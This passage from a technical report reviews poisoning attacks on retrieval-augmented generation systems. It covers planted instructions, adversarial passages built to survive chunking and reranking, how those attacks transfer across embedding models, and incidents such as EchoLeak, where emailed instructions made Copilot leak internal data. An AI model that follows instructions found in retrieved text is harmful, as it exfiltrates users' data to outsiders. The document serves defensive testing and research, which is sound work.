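Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested a much simpler attack. They used 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and 323 from NFCorpus, a collection on health and nutrition. For each query they planted five documents that contained the query itself followed by unrelated instructions. The table shows how often at least one of the five entered the top ten:

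| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| Latent semantic analysis (LSA) | 100% | 82.4% |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% |

LSA is an older method that builds vectors based on which words occur together, while BGE-small is a modern embedding model. When the planted documents contained only the query, BGE-small had 100 percent exposure on both collections.

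The type of planted text can reconcile this result with Thornton's. Keyword search gives a low rank to text that an optimizer has tuned to one embedding model, because such text often lacks the question's words, but it gives a high rank to text that repeats the question. On NFCorpus, adding BM25 to LSA raised exposure from 82.4 to 91.0 percent, and the hybrid was more exposed than either method alone. Pereira and colleagues also planted text that repeats the question, which helps explain why BM25 did worst in their comparison. But vector search isn't reliably safer against such text, since BGE-small was more exposed than BM25 on NFCorpus.

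Hybrid retrieval stops the attack that requires an embedding model and a program to optimize the text, but not the simpler one, which requires only a guess at what people will ask. With hybrid retrieval, this simpler attack needed a single planted document to reach 100 percent exposure on SciFact and 88.9 percent on NFCorpus. It can also work when the guess is incomplete. For 162 longer SciFact queries, planting five documents with two randomly chosen words from the query gave 39.5 percent exposure, and four words gave 89.5 percent.

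An operator could filter out documents that contain too many of the question's words. Sung and colleagues tested this by giving rarer words more weight and rejecting any document above a set level of overlap. They measured the cost with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. The table shows results for the combined search, with the nDCG scores taken on clean collections:

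| Filter | Collection | Exposure, full query planted | Exposure, four words planted | nDCG without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SciFact | 100% | 94.0% | 0.465 |
| None | NFCorpus | 91.0% | 90.1% | 0.267 |
| Reject at 95% overlap | SciFact | 0% | 78.0% | 0.440 |
| Reject at 95% overlap | NFCorpus | 0% | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| Reject at 40% overlap | SciFact | – | 5.3% | 0.082 |
| Reject at 40% overlap | NFCorpus | – | 0.3% | 0.065 |

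The 95 percent filter removed every document that repeated the whole query. It reduced search quality only slightly on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus, where queries average only about 2.5 significant words. Relevant documents often contain all of those words, so the filter rejects them too. Tightening the filter to catch the four-word attack made search nearly useless on both collections.

Attackers can also avoid the filter by leaving the question out of the documents they plant. *CamoDocs* (2026) does this and also spreads out the documents' vectors so that they don't form a conspicuous cluster. It finds that defences can easily filter attacks that include the question. This is true of Sung and colleagues' 95 percent filter, but the finding doesn't account for that filter's drawbacks on short queries.

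### Some embedding models are much easier to attack

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked eight embedding models with full access to each one. They planted 50 short documents in collections of millions, each optimized for a group of training questions. They then measured exposure in the top 20 for questions that they hadn't used to build the attack:

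| Embedding model | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 use an older design, and the other six derive from large language models. Newer models aren't always more resistant to poisoning. ReasonEmbed builds on a Qwen3 language model and is designed for questions that need reasoning, but its exposure on MS MARCO was 10.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the general-purpose Qwen3 embedding model.

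The zeros for GTE show only that this attack failed, and the model may still be vulnerable to others. The optimizer produced strings of word fragments in several languages, and the study didn't test planting plain questions. A team that moved from Contriever to GTE and tested only with optimized strings would see exposure fall from about 95 percent to zero, but wouldn't learn whether planting plain questions works against GTE.

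A new model may also use a different similarity measure. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product can give a chunk a higher score just because its vector is longer. The two measures give the same scores if all vectors have length 1. With Contriever, Zhang and colleagues found that the dot product was generally more vulnerable, especially to attackers with access to the retriever. One attack, which makes the system refuse to answer any question containing a trigger phrase, succeeded for 0 percent of questions on NQ with cosine similarity and 97 percent with the dot product.

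### Whether planted text survives a change of model

A document planted before a migration stays in the store and gets a new vector along with everything else. Whether it still ranks highly depends on whether the attack transfers to the new embedding model.

The optimized strings mostly don't transfer. Li and colleagues planted documents built against one model, unchanged, in the other models' collections and found them largely ineffective. Thornton found something similar in a small case study on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Documents built for other collections and another embedding model failed in all three scenarios, while documents rebuilt for the company's collection and model ranked first or second in all three. Because both the collection and the model changed, it's unclear from this test which mattered more.

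Other attacks transfer well:

- *RefineRAG* optimized text for Contriever and reached attack success rates of up to 70 percent on NQ with two other retrievers. One was a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO.
- *CamoDocs* built documents with one embedding model and found that they also worked on several others, including a small Qwen3 model and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.
- *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write the planted text. Training it against one embedding model helped mainly against that model, while training against three also raised attack success on models outside the three.
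- *Joint-GCG* (2025) found strong transfer between BGE and Contriever, particularly from BGE to Contriever. That direction is unsurprising, since Contriever was by far the easiest model to attack in Li and colleagues' tests.

A likely explanation is that nonsense strings exploit quirks of one model, while any good model embeds readable text on the right subject near the question. *Joint-GCG* is a partial exception. It also optimizes text using a model's gradients, but that text can still transfer, at least between older models.

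None of these studies follows one working system through an upgrade, and there seems to be no published before-and-after test of this kind. The nearest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Contriever with Contriever-MS, the same model after further training on MS MARCO. They also tested a third retriever, ANCE. The table shows attack success rates on the medium expansion of NQ for four attacks that don't use the retriever to write their text:

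| Attack | Contriever | Contriever-MS | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box version | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| Planted instruction | 18% | 50% | 49% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 15% | 66% | 13% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 46% | 74% | 56% |

All four attacks were more successful after the further training, and CorruptRAG-AS was more than four times as successful. The change came from retrieval. For CorruptRAG-AS, a measure combining how many planted texts the search found and how much of the result list they filled rose from 0.07 to 0.54. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers train retrievers to bring questions close to correct passages without accounting for planted ones. Training that improves ordinary search may therefore also help the retriever find planted texts that look like good answers.

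Whether the test could detect this change depended on the collection. On the original NQ, CorruptRAG-AS's success rate rose only from 90 to 99 percent because it was already high. A team that tested only on that collection would have missed the much larger increase elsewhere.

These are laboratory comparisons of research models that hold the other settings constant. A real upgrade often changes the chunking, the similarity measure and k as well, and the interactions Pereira and colleagues found suggest that the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate ones. Thornton re-embedded the Wikipedia articles as a check and got the same result in nine trials, which is too few to detect a moderate change.

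### Large collections and approximate search

Most of these experiments use exact search, while large systems usually use approximate search over a graph that links neighbouring vectors, rather than documents as in Pereira and colleagues' study. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured how poisoning works in HNSW, the most common index of this type.

The first experiments tested two earlier attacks on new questions about the same topics. PoisonedRAG, which targets particular questions, had 90.8 percent exposure in a collection of 10,000 documents but only 9.6 percent in one of 100,000. Topic-FlipRAG, which targets whole topics, fell from 93.7 percent at 10,000 documents to 9.2 percent at 500,000. Exposure fell because more clean documents were competing for the same places in the search results. Approximate search lowered exposure further. Even for the questions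 the attacker had prepared for, Topic-FlipRAG's exposure was 8.6 points lower than with exact search at 500,000 documents and 17.4 points lower at one million.

Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of index. Most of the planted documents cover different groups of questions, and a few central ones link the set, so a search that reaches one tends to find others. With 40 planted documents among two million, exposure was 72.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for PoisonedRAG and 1.8 percent for Topic-FlipRAG. After a change of embedding model, exposure was still 59.6 percent with all-mpnet and 66.3 percent with GTE-base, although the researchers hadn't tuned the documents for either.

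Reducing k from 5 to 3 lowered exposure from 72.5 to 64.2 percent, but attack success fell only from 29.5 to 27.4 percent. When a planted document was retrieved, the smaller set of results contained less clean text to contradict it.

A test on a small copy of a collection, say 10,000 documents with exact search, would therefore greatly overstate the danger of the older attacks. It would also miss the advantage that Chen and colleagues' attack gains from the graph. That advantage was 8.9 points when the search kept only 16 candidates and less than one point when it kept 256.

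Lengthening the search's candidate list also makes planted documents more likely to be found. With 60 planted documents among two million, exposure rose from 68.5 percent with 16 candidates to 73.8 percent with 128, then levelled off at 74.1 percent with 256. Engineers who lengthen the list to recover results lost to a permission filter can expect a similar small increase, but weakening the filter would be far riskier.

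## Poisoning experiments that vary chunking and reranking

Most poisoning experiments index each planted document whole and pass the search results straight to the language model. Many real pipelines instead split documents into chunks and use a reranker to select which retrieved chunks enter the prompt. Either step can block an attack. Chunking may separate the words that get the text retrieved from the words that mislead the model, and a reranker may drop text that resembles the question without answering it. In one study, the two steps together reduced a well-known attack's success rate from 88 to 13 percent. But this protection depends on settings that teams often change, and attacks designed for pipelines with both steps lose little of their effectiveness.

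### How much of an attack survives chunking

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that older attacks fail in real pipelines because attackers optimize whole documents while the search ranks chunks. They measure the loss with the signal retention rate. For a question q and a planted document d, it is

SRR = (highest similarity between q and any chunk of d) / (similarity between q and the whole of d)

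Suppose a planted document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question. If it is split into four small chunks with similarities of 0.24, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, the rate is 0.24 / 0.80, or 0.30. If it is split into two larger chunks with similarities of 0.56 and 0.15, the rate is 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.70.

Nie and colleagues calculated the rate for 100 documents on Natural Questions (NQ). With 128-character chunks, three older attacks had median rates of 0.30 to 0.34. With 512-character chunks, the medians were about 0.39 higher, at roughly 0.7. The researchers set the survival threshold at 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably keep a chunk. At the smallest chunk size, every document from the older attacks fell below this threshold, compared with 7 percent of documents from the researchers' own attack, CRCP, which had medians of 0.81 and 0.95.

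Planted text that fails with small chunks could therefore start working when the chunks are enlarged, even though nobody edited it. This is an inference from the similarity scores, because the detailed results by chunk size cover only the new attack. *Confundo* offers some independent support, since several older attacks in its experiments succeeded more often with larger chunks.

The threshold may not carry over to other systems. The rate compares a planted chunk with its own source document and does not account for the clean chunks it has to outrank. The rate also depends on the embedding model. Tacheny found that even quite different sentences have a similarity of about 0.8 with gte-base and e5-base. With these models, almost any chunk would therefore keep more than 0.70 of its document's score.

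### An older attack and one built for chunks

The main experiment compared a simple pipeline with one that added both chunking and reranking. These are the attack success rates on NQ with GPT-4o as the language model:

| Attack | Search only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

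CRCP builds a planted document from short passages that each make sense alone, and checks them against a stand-in reranker. Across six language models and three datasets, it succeeded for 89 to 96 percent of questions in the full pipeline, compared with 12 to 37 percent for older attacks.

Nie and colleagues also tested CRCP with late chunking and with the ordinary method of embedding each chunk separately, which they call early chunking. The table averages their results for NQ and GPT-4o over three retrievers and two rerankers:

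| Chunk size | Early chunking | Late chunking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 characters | 82.3% | 72.1% | 10.2 points |
| 256 characters | 86.5% | 81.8% | 4.7 points |
| 512 characters | 92.0% | 89.7% | 2.4 points |

Even an attack built to withstand chunking worked better as the chunks grew. Late chunking weakened the attack, probably by diluting the planted wording with the surrounding text, but the benefit nearly disappeared with 512-character chunks. The gain is small, and late chunking also lets restricted text influence the ranking of permitted chunks.

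### Doubts about the size of the effect

The main comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so their effects can't be separated directly. CRCP's 92 percent in that comparison matches its average with 512-character chunks and is well above its 82 percent with 128-character chunks, which suggests that the comparison used the larger size. If so, the older attacks still had about 0.7 of their signal, close to the survival threshold. PoisonedRAG nevertheless succeeded for only 13 percent of questions, so the reranker probably caused most of the drop in its success.

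PoisonedRAG's low retention rate is also hard to explain. The attack normally places the target question at the start of the planted text. One NQ question, "who defeated the last remaining roman army in europe", has 52 characters, so a 128-character chunk would hold all of it and the start of the false answer. That chunk should resemble the question about as closely as the whole document does, so the rate should be near 1 instead of 0.32. Nie and colleagues don't state how long the planted documents were or where the question appeared in them. A long document with the question in the middle might explain the figure, but that would be an unusual version of the attack.

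They then removed parts of CRCP one at a time to see which mattered most. The text and the table of results disagree:

| Part removed | Success rate in the table | Drop in the table | Drop given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the reranker | 55.8% | 36 points | 36 points |
| Coherence within each chunk | 43.4% | 49 points | 19 points |
| Resistance to shifted boundaries | 61.3% | 31 points | 11 points |

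The researchers conclude that fit with the reranker matters most, but their table suggests that coherence does. Confusingly, another test found that cutting the weight on the reranker part to a quarter of its normal value lowered the success rate to 46 percent, while removing the part completely lowered it only to 56 percent.

The success rates may also overstate the harm. In the simple pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 88.2 percent of questions, while the system answered 32.6 percent correctly. These add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the answers were counted both as correct and as successful attacks. Such answers may have mentioned both the correct answer and the false one, which does less harm than stating only the false one.

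These problems make the exact figures unreliable. The broad finding that older attacks do much worse in a fuller pipeline is more reliable, because another team found that reranking alone greatly reduced attack success.

### What a reranker stops

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker without describing any chunking. They planted five documents for each of 500 questions per dataset. The search fetched 100 candidates and the reranker passed five to the language model. The researchers had trained the reranker on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset, using only clean passages. The table shows attack success on NQ with Llama 3 8B:

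| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box version | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain false passage | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| P²A, written to suit rerankers | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| P³A, also tuned to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

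A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can detect a passage that repeats the question and then gives an instruction instead of an answer. However, it scores relevance and doesn't check whether a relevant answer is true. With reranking, the success rate of the plain false passages, which used no trick to get retrieved, fell by only about a quarter. P²A uses fluent false passages that answer the question directly, so it needs no access to the reranker, and it still succeeded for nearly two thirds of questions.

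Before reranking, Yang and colleagues appended the question to every candidate so that planted text gained no advantage from containing the question. Many pipelines lack this step. The results don't separate its effect from the reranker's, and a standard reranker without it may protect less.

The protection also varied with the embedding model. When Yang and colleagues kept the MiniLM reranker but replaced Contriever with ANCE, the success rate of planted instructions on HotpotQA rose from 10.4 to 64.0 percent, and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 16.2 to 57.0 percent. On the other two datasets, the success rates of the older attacks changed by at most 7 points. The researchers don't discuss the jump, but one possible reason is that a reranker can choose only from the candidates it receives, and ANCE may have found fewer good clean passages for HotpotQA's multi-document questions. Without results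 for ANCE with no reranker, it is unclear whether the reranker became less effective or the attacks were already stronger before reranking. Either way, a team that switched from Contriever to ANCE and kept its reranker would have had a serious security regression.

P²A also succeeded less often on NQ when the reranker had more candidates to choose from. Its success rate was 76.4 percent of questions with 40 candidates and 63.0 percent with 100. The language model received five candidates in both cases, so the larger pool made the planted text compete with more clean text without adding anything to the prompt. An engineer who shrinks the pool to make the system faster could therefore make poisoning easier.

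Reranking had a weaker effect in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), which planted one fluent document per question, built from a real passage on the subject. Adding a reranker reduced exposure in the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 percent and attack success from 57.5 to 46.8 percent. When Qian adapted the attack to that reranker, the rates rose to 79.4 and 51.2 percent. Two larger rerankers reduced exposure from the original attack further, to about 68 or 69 percent, but Qian didn't test adapted attacks against them. The smaller drop makes sense if rerankers mainly remove text that reads badly as an answer, because these planted documents were mostly genuine prose.

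*Confundo* also found that reranking had little effect. Its attack succeeded for 78 percent of questions with a reranker, compared with 88 percent in its usual setup. Its explanation is that the order of the retrieved chunks hardly changes the language model's answer. That explanation would fit a reranker that only reorders the chunks already going into the prompt, but Yang and colleagues' reranker discarded 95 of every 100 candidates. A team should check how many chunks its reranker drops before counting on it for protection.

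Replacing one reranker with another may not help much either. Yang and colleagues tuned planted text to the MiniLM reranker, and it succeeded for 72.8 percent of HotpotQA questions. The same text succeeded for 65.8 percent with the ELECTRA reranker.

### Why 512 and 768 tokens gave the same result

Pereira and colleagues tested chunking separately as part of their 432 configurations, comparing chunks of 512 and 768 tokens and overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens. None of their six measures, including exposure and attack success, changed consistently or substantially. They did not use a reranker.

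The two studies used very different chunk sizes. Nie and colleagues give theirs in characters, and English text has about four characters per token, so their largest chunks held about 128 tokens, a quarter of the size of the smallest ones Pereira and colleagues used. Nie and colleagues' smallest chunks held about 32 tokens, or some 20 words, which is shorter than many sentences and far below normal practice. If they wrote "characters" but meant tokens, their range would be more realistic and would include 512 tokens, but then most short planted texts would fit in a single chunk and the low retention rates would be even harder to explain.

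A simple calculation shows why the range matters. Suppose a planted text of L tokens sits at a random position in a long document. If each chunk has c tokens and starts s tokens after the one before, the chance that at least one chunk contains the whole text is

P = (c − L + 1) / s

up to a maximum of 1, and it is zero if L is larger than c. The table applies this to planted texts of three lengths:

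| Chunk size and overlap | 40 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens, none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 128 tokens, none | 70% | 23% | 0% |
| 512 tokens, 64 | 100% | 92% | 81% |
| 512 tokens, 100 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 768 tokens, 64 | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| 768 tokens, 100 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Pereira and colleagues tested the settings in the last four rows, which barely differ. The first two rows match the smallest and largest chunks in Nie and colleagues' study, assuming no overlap. Increasing the chunk size from 128 to 512 tokens would make a large difference to a 100-token text, but increasing it from 512 to 768 would make very little.

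The type of attack also made a null result likely. Pereira and colleagues planted a single paragraph for each question. If that paragraph was its own document and shorter than 512 tokens, it would have stayed whole under all four settings. Their finding is good evidence that teams already using large chunks needn't worry much about modest adjustments. It doesn't cover text planted inside a long document, or a change from small chunks to large ones.

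*Confundo* used smaller chunks, of 128 tokens, and its results show that the length of the planted text can reverse the effect of chunk size. Its planted texts averaged 31 words, and they succeeded slightly less often as chunks grew, because the surrounding text diluted them. Texts from AuthChain, an older attack, averaged 115 words, or about 150 tokens, so 128-token chunks would always split a text of average length. AuthChain's texts still succeeded for 54 percent of questions, so splitting a text doesn't necessarily disable the attack.

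Splitting a poisoned text into chunks may weaken its false message more than it reduces the text's chance of being retrieved. When *Confundo*'s text generator was trained without the steps that prepare it for real pipelines, its texts still appeared in the results for 91 percent of questions, down from 100 percent. The attack's success rate with Llama 3 8B fell much further, from 88 to 59 percent. A test that measures only whether poisoned texts are retrieved would miss most of that drop.

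### When a cut separates an instruction from its bait

Whether a planted instruction works depends on where chunk boundaries fall. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) divides the planted text into a trigger fragment, which serves only to get the text retrieved, and an attack fragment, which contains the instruction. A trigger of as few as ten tokens could bring the text into the top results, even in collections of millions of documents.

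If a chunk boundary separates the trigger from the instruction, the search finds the harmless chunk that contains the trigger but may never retrieve the next chunk, which contains the instruction. Larger chunks and more overlap make this separation less likely.

Window expansion, which adds the neighbouring chunks to each search result, can undo the separation completely. The search matches the trigger, and the expansion step fetches the instruction from the chunk beside it. If expansion runs after the reranker, the instruction reaches the prompt without being scored. Parent-document retrieval, which replaces a matching chunk with its whole document or section, has the same effect. None of these studies measured this, but it follows from how the features work. A team might switch to small chunks for more precise search and add window expansion to restore the lost context. The search would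 still find the same planted chunk, so exposure could stay the same after expansion is added while the attack success rate rises.

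## Evidence from incidents and vulnerability reports

Researchers, customers and vendors have documented deployed systems that retrieved text a user wasn't allowed to read, or text that an outsider had planted. Nobody seems to have publicly attributed such a failure to a new embedding model, a new chunking method or a different retrieval depth. In several cases, though, a product's protection worked under one configuration and failed under another, so changing a setting could have removed it.

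Many of the reports have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### Planted content

The best documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could email instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal text to the outsider.

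A permission filter wouldn't have blocked the email, because employees may read their own mail. But the email had no effect until it ranked highly for a question the employee asked. Ravia's team at Aim Security therefore used one long email on many subjects, expecting Copilot to split it into chunks that would each match different questions. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for various topics. Chunking may therefore have helped this attack, although it weakened the older attacks that Nie and colleagues tested. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it used vector search.

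The team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the CVE on June 11. The paper calls the attack the first known case of planted instructions extracting data from a production AI system, but reports no evidence that anyone used it outside research. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

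Microsoft has since added a control that deals with retrieval directly. In August 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) described a preview setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from drawing on external emails. The new controls were slow to take effect when Redmond (2026) tested them in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*. A test run just after someone turns the setting on could therefore fail even if the setting is correct.

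GeminiJack was a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search products. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records that planted instructions could extract text from Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and that Google patched the flaw after researchers at Noma Labs reported it. The entry says the flaw led to harm, but it describes only the researchers' discovery and the patch.

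Other flaws let unauthorized people add text to the store. In LibreChat, an open-source chat application, users could upload files to the search collection of another person's assistant without permission, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-69220*. Version 0.8.2-rc2 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57476* describes a more serious flaw in AI Assist for Customer, a Deloitte product. Outsiders who knew certain parameters could read from or add to its document store without logging in, until the service restricted network access and required authentication on March 25, 2026. Before these fixes, a poisoning test that assumed only trusted staff could add documents would have understated the risk in either product.

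### Missing filters

LobeHub, also known as LobeChat, is an open-source AI application whose search didn't filter results by user. VulnCheck's *LobeHub 2.2.9*, which credits George Chen with the finding, explains that a user could retrieve the text of someone else's file by supplying its identifier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59098* (2026), published on July 2, lists versions through 2.2.9 as affected and doesn't name a fixed version.

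Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, inserted user input into search filters without sanitizing it. Spring's March 17 advisory, *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), warns that a logged-in user could change a filter and reach unauthorized documents. The flaw affected applications that relied on these filters to keep customers' data separate or enforce roles.

Some operators left out access control altogether. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Legit Security found hundreds of language model servers and vector databases leaking data online, including emails, financial records and API keys for other services. Operators have since secured most of these systems. The problem also occurs outside RAG. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for any search index of private documents that is open to people who lack permission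 to see the originals.

### Unfiltered read paths

A company can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat from processing it. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported on January 21, 2026 that the policy wasn't working and Copilot was summarizing protected emails. In its February 3 advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared unaffected.

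The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that, according to Microsoft's alerts, the company identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours, although the episode lasted 28 days. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the start of a staged fix to February 10. Microsoft later told Neowin that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide.

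Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, because the emails were the users' own. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for England's National Health Service (NHS), which said the fault did not expose patient information, according to TahawulTech. A leakage test would have missed this failure, since users may read the emails they write. The failed rule governed what Copilot may process, which a team has to test separately from what each user may read.

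In Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform, three of five code paths that fetch text for the language model queried the vector store without checking access, according to OSV's *GHSA-h36f-rqpx-j5wx* (2026), a May 8 advisory for CVE-2026-44560. A user who knew a file's identifier could keep extracting its contents after the owner revoked access. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw, but the fix didn't work in every configuration. Corgea's *Open WebUI* reports that version 0.9.5 still leaked private chunks when it used the vector database Milvus in a mode that keeps several customers' data in shared storage. A specially written collection name could pass the permission check and then bypass the database's filter. Vulners' *GHSA-P5CP-R7RG-QPXC Open WebUI* (2026) dates the advisory for this second flaw to June 17, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-54019 Open WebUI* lists versions before 0.9.6 as affected.

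A separate retrieval service can also let users bypass the application's checks. LibreChat's service rejected requests without a login token but accepted the tokens of ordinary users, who could then query it directly (CVE-2025-41258). SBA Research tested this in December 2025, and Openwall (2026) published its report in March.

Two other products checked a user's access to the text they requested but not to the text linked to it. In the discussion platform Discourse, the AI helper for explaining posts checked whether the user could see the post being explained, but not whether they could see the post it replied to. OSV's *CVE-2026-44785* (2026) records fixes in versions 2026.1.4, 2026.3.1 and 2026.4.1. OpenSearch, one of the search systems that Espiritu and Cash tested, failed to apply document permissions to searches that follow links between parent and child documents, according to GCVE's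 *GHSA-X83W-23JP-G6PW* (2026). Versions 2.19.4 and 3.2.0 fixed that flaw.

### Wrong labels and group data

In Onyx, an open-source AI platform, a user with limited management rights could add accounts to any group. As Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63178* explains, the search filter then let those accounts retrieve the group's documents. Version 4.3.0 added the missing check. Open WebUI had a related flaw until version 0.9.5. Checkmarx's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* describes how a user who knew the identifier of another person's file could attach the file to their own knowledge base and retrieve its text.

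Most permission errors can probably expose files without an attacker. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, December 2026) reported security experts' warning that Copilot shows employees only what they have permission to see, which is often a great deal. For example, an employee may never open a layoff plan that someone shared with the whole company by mistake, but an assistant can find it in answer to a vague question. Better retrieval makes such files easier to find, so a successful upgrade could expose more of them.

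### Deleted text and withdrawn access

Discourse also provides the closest case of deleted text reappearing. According to Vulners, Discourse's outdated cached AI summaries could reveal removed content to visitors who couldn't generate a new one (CVE-2026-32244). Discourse fixed this in version 2026.1.4 and three other releases. The flaw involved cached summaries, not a vector index, and there seems to be no detailed public case in which a company's RAG search kept returning a deleted document. Eric's tutorial experiment remains the clearest demonstration.

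There is better evidence that users can keep access after their permissions are withdrawn. Open WebUI's May advisory describes a user retrieving a file after losing access to it. Mattermost, a workplace chat program, had a flaw that may be similar. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49810* states that versions 10.5.0 to 10.5.8 didn't check access rights at the time of access, so a user could read a discussion thread through posts written by AI.

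### Whether a configuration change caused any of these failures

The reports describe the faulty code, but generally not what a particular company had changed before the fault appeared. Neowin asked whether a bug involving Copilot and confidential emails had always existed or came from a recent change. Microsoft didn't specify which in its statement, and its fix doesn't settle the question because a configuration update could correct either kind of bug.

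Four flaws nevertheless depended on how an operator had set up the product or its index:

| Product | Where the protection worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI before 0.9.0 | Giving the model a whole file | Retrieving chunks of the file, the default |
| Open WebUI 0.9.5 | Default vector store | Milvus with shared storage for several customers |
| OpenSearch, 2026 flaw | Searches without parent-child links | Searches that follow those links |
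| OpenSearch, 2022 flaw | Ordinary indices | Indices behind data streams |

A data stream is an OpenSearch feature for records that arrive continuously, such as logs. GCVE's *CVE-2022-41918* (2022) reports that versions 1.3.7 and 2.4.0 fixed a flaw involving data streams.

Open WebUI's Milvus flaw is the closest public example of a security regression caused by a setting. A team running version 0.9.5 with the default store would have lost protection against this attack by switching to the affected Milvus mode, even if it changed no permissions. The advisory recommends adding a regression test for that mode. The earlier Open WebUI flaw involves a more routine change. A team might switch to chunk retrieval because its files had grown too long to give the model in full, and the switch would remove the permission check.

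The 2026 OpenSearch flaw could have affected a team that changed its chunking to adopt parent-document retrieval. If the team used OpenSearch's parent-child feature to link chunks to their documents, its searches would have started following links that the permission rules didn't cover. No company is reported to have lost protection in these ways, but the flaws made all three sequences possible.

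### Why such failures might go unreported

The CVE catalogue covers flaws in products that many people use. If a company's own migration script drops the permission labels, the fault exists only at that company, so there is usually no product to list. The company can restore the labels without telling anyone outside. Where the law requires it to report a leak of personal data, the public account may give only "technical error" as the cause.

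Providers of hosted services disclose little about a vulnerability even when it has a CVE record. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the record for the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot, has a dash where the affected version should be. Outsiders can't see when Microsoft changes Copilot's embedding model or chunking, so they can't link a leak to such a change.

A company may not notice a leak. *Your Embeddings Don't Know the Contractor Was Off-Boarded* (Pan, 2026) points out that when an assistant retrieves text from the copy in its index, the original system's access log records no read. An auditor who checks only that log would find nothing. Other failures are too rare for casual testing to catch. NVD's *CVE-2023-31141* describes an OpenSearch flaw that could occur only if two requests reached the same server at the moment it cleared a cache, which happened once every four hours.

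Even a published report can omit a change's role in an incident. In the earlier example of the unlabelled contract clause, an investigator would find the missing label and might never ask why the clause hadn't appeared before.

For these reasons, the lack of reported failures attributed to a migration is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. The published cases can't establish how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many RAG systems exist or how many questions they answer. Three of the flaws described here are in Open WebUI, but that may be due more to its popularity and publicly readable code than to weak security. Most of the reports describe what a deliberate attacker could do, although customers came across the failure involving Copilot and confidential emails in ordinary use.

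The cases are strong evidence that real products lose permission checks on particular paths, rely on wrong permission data and retrieve planted text. They support the concern about configuration changes only indirectly. A company's retrieval results from before and after a migration would be better evidence, but no company seems to have published them.

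## Tests that permissions still hold

A permission test runs a search as a particular user and checks the chunks that come back. It fails if any of them is a chunk the user isn't allowed to read. A candidate configuration that leaks once in 3,000 searches needs fixing, even if the baseline leaked twice.

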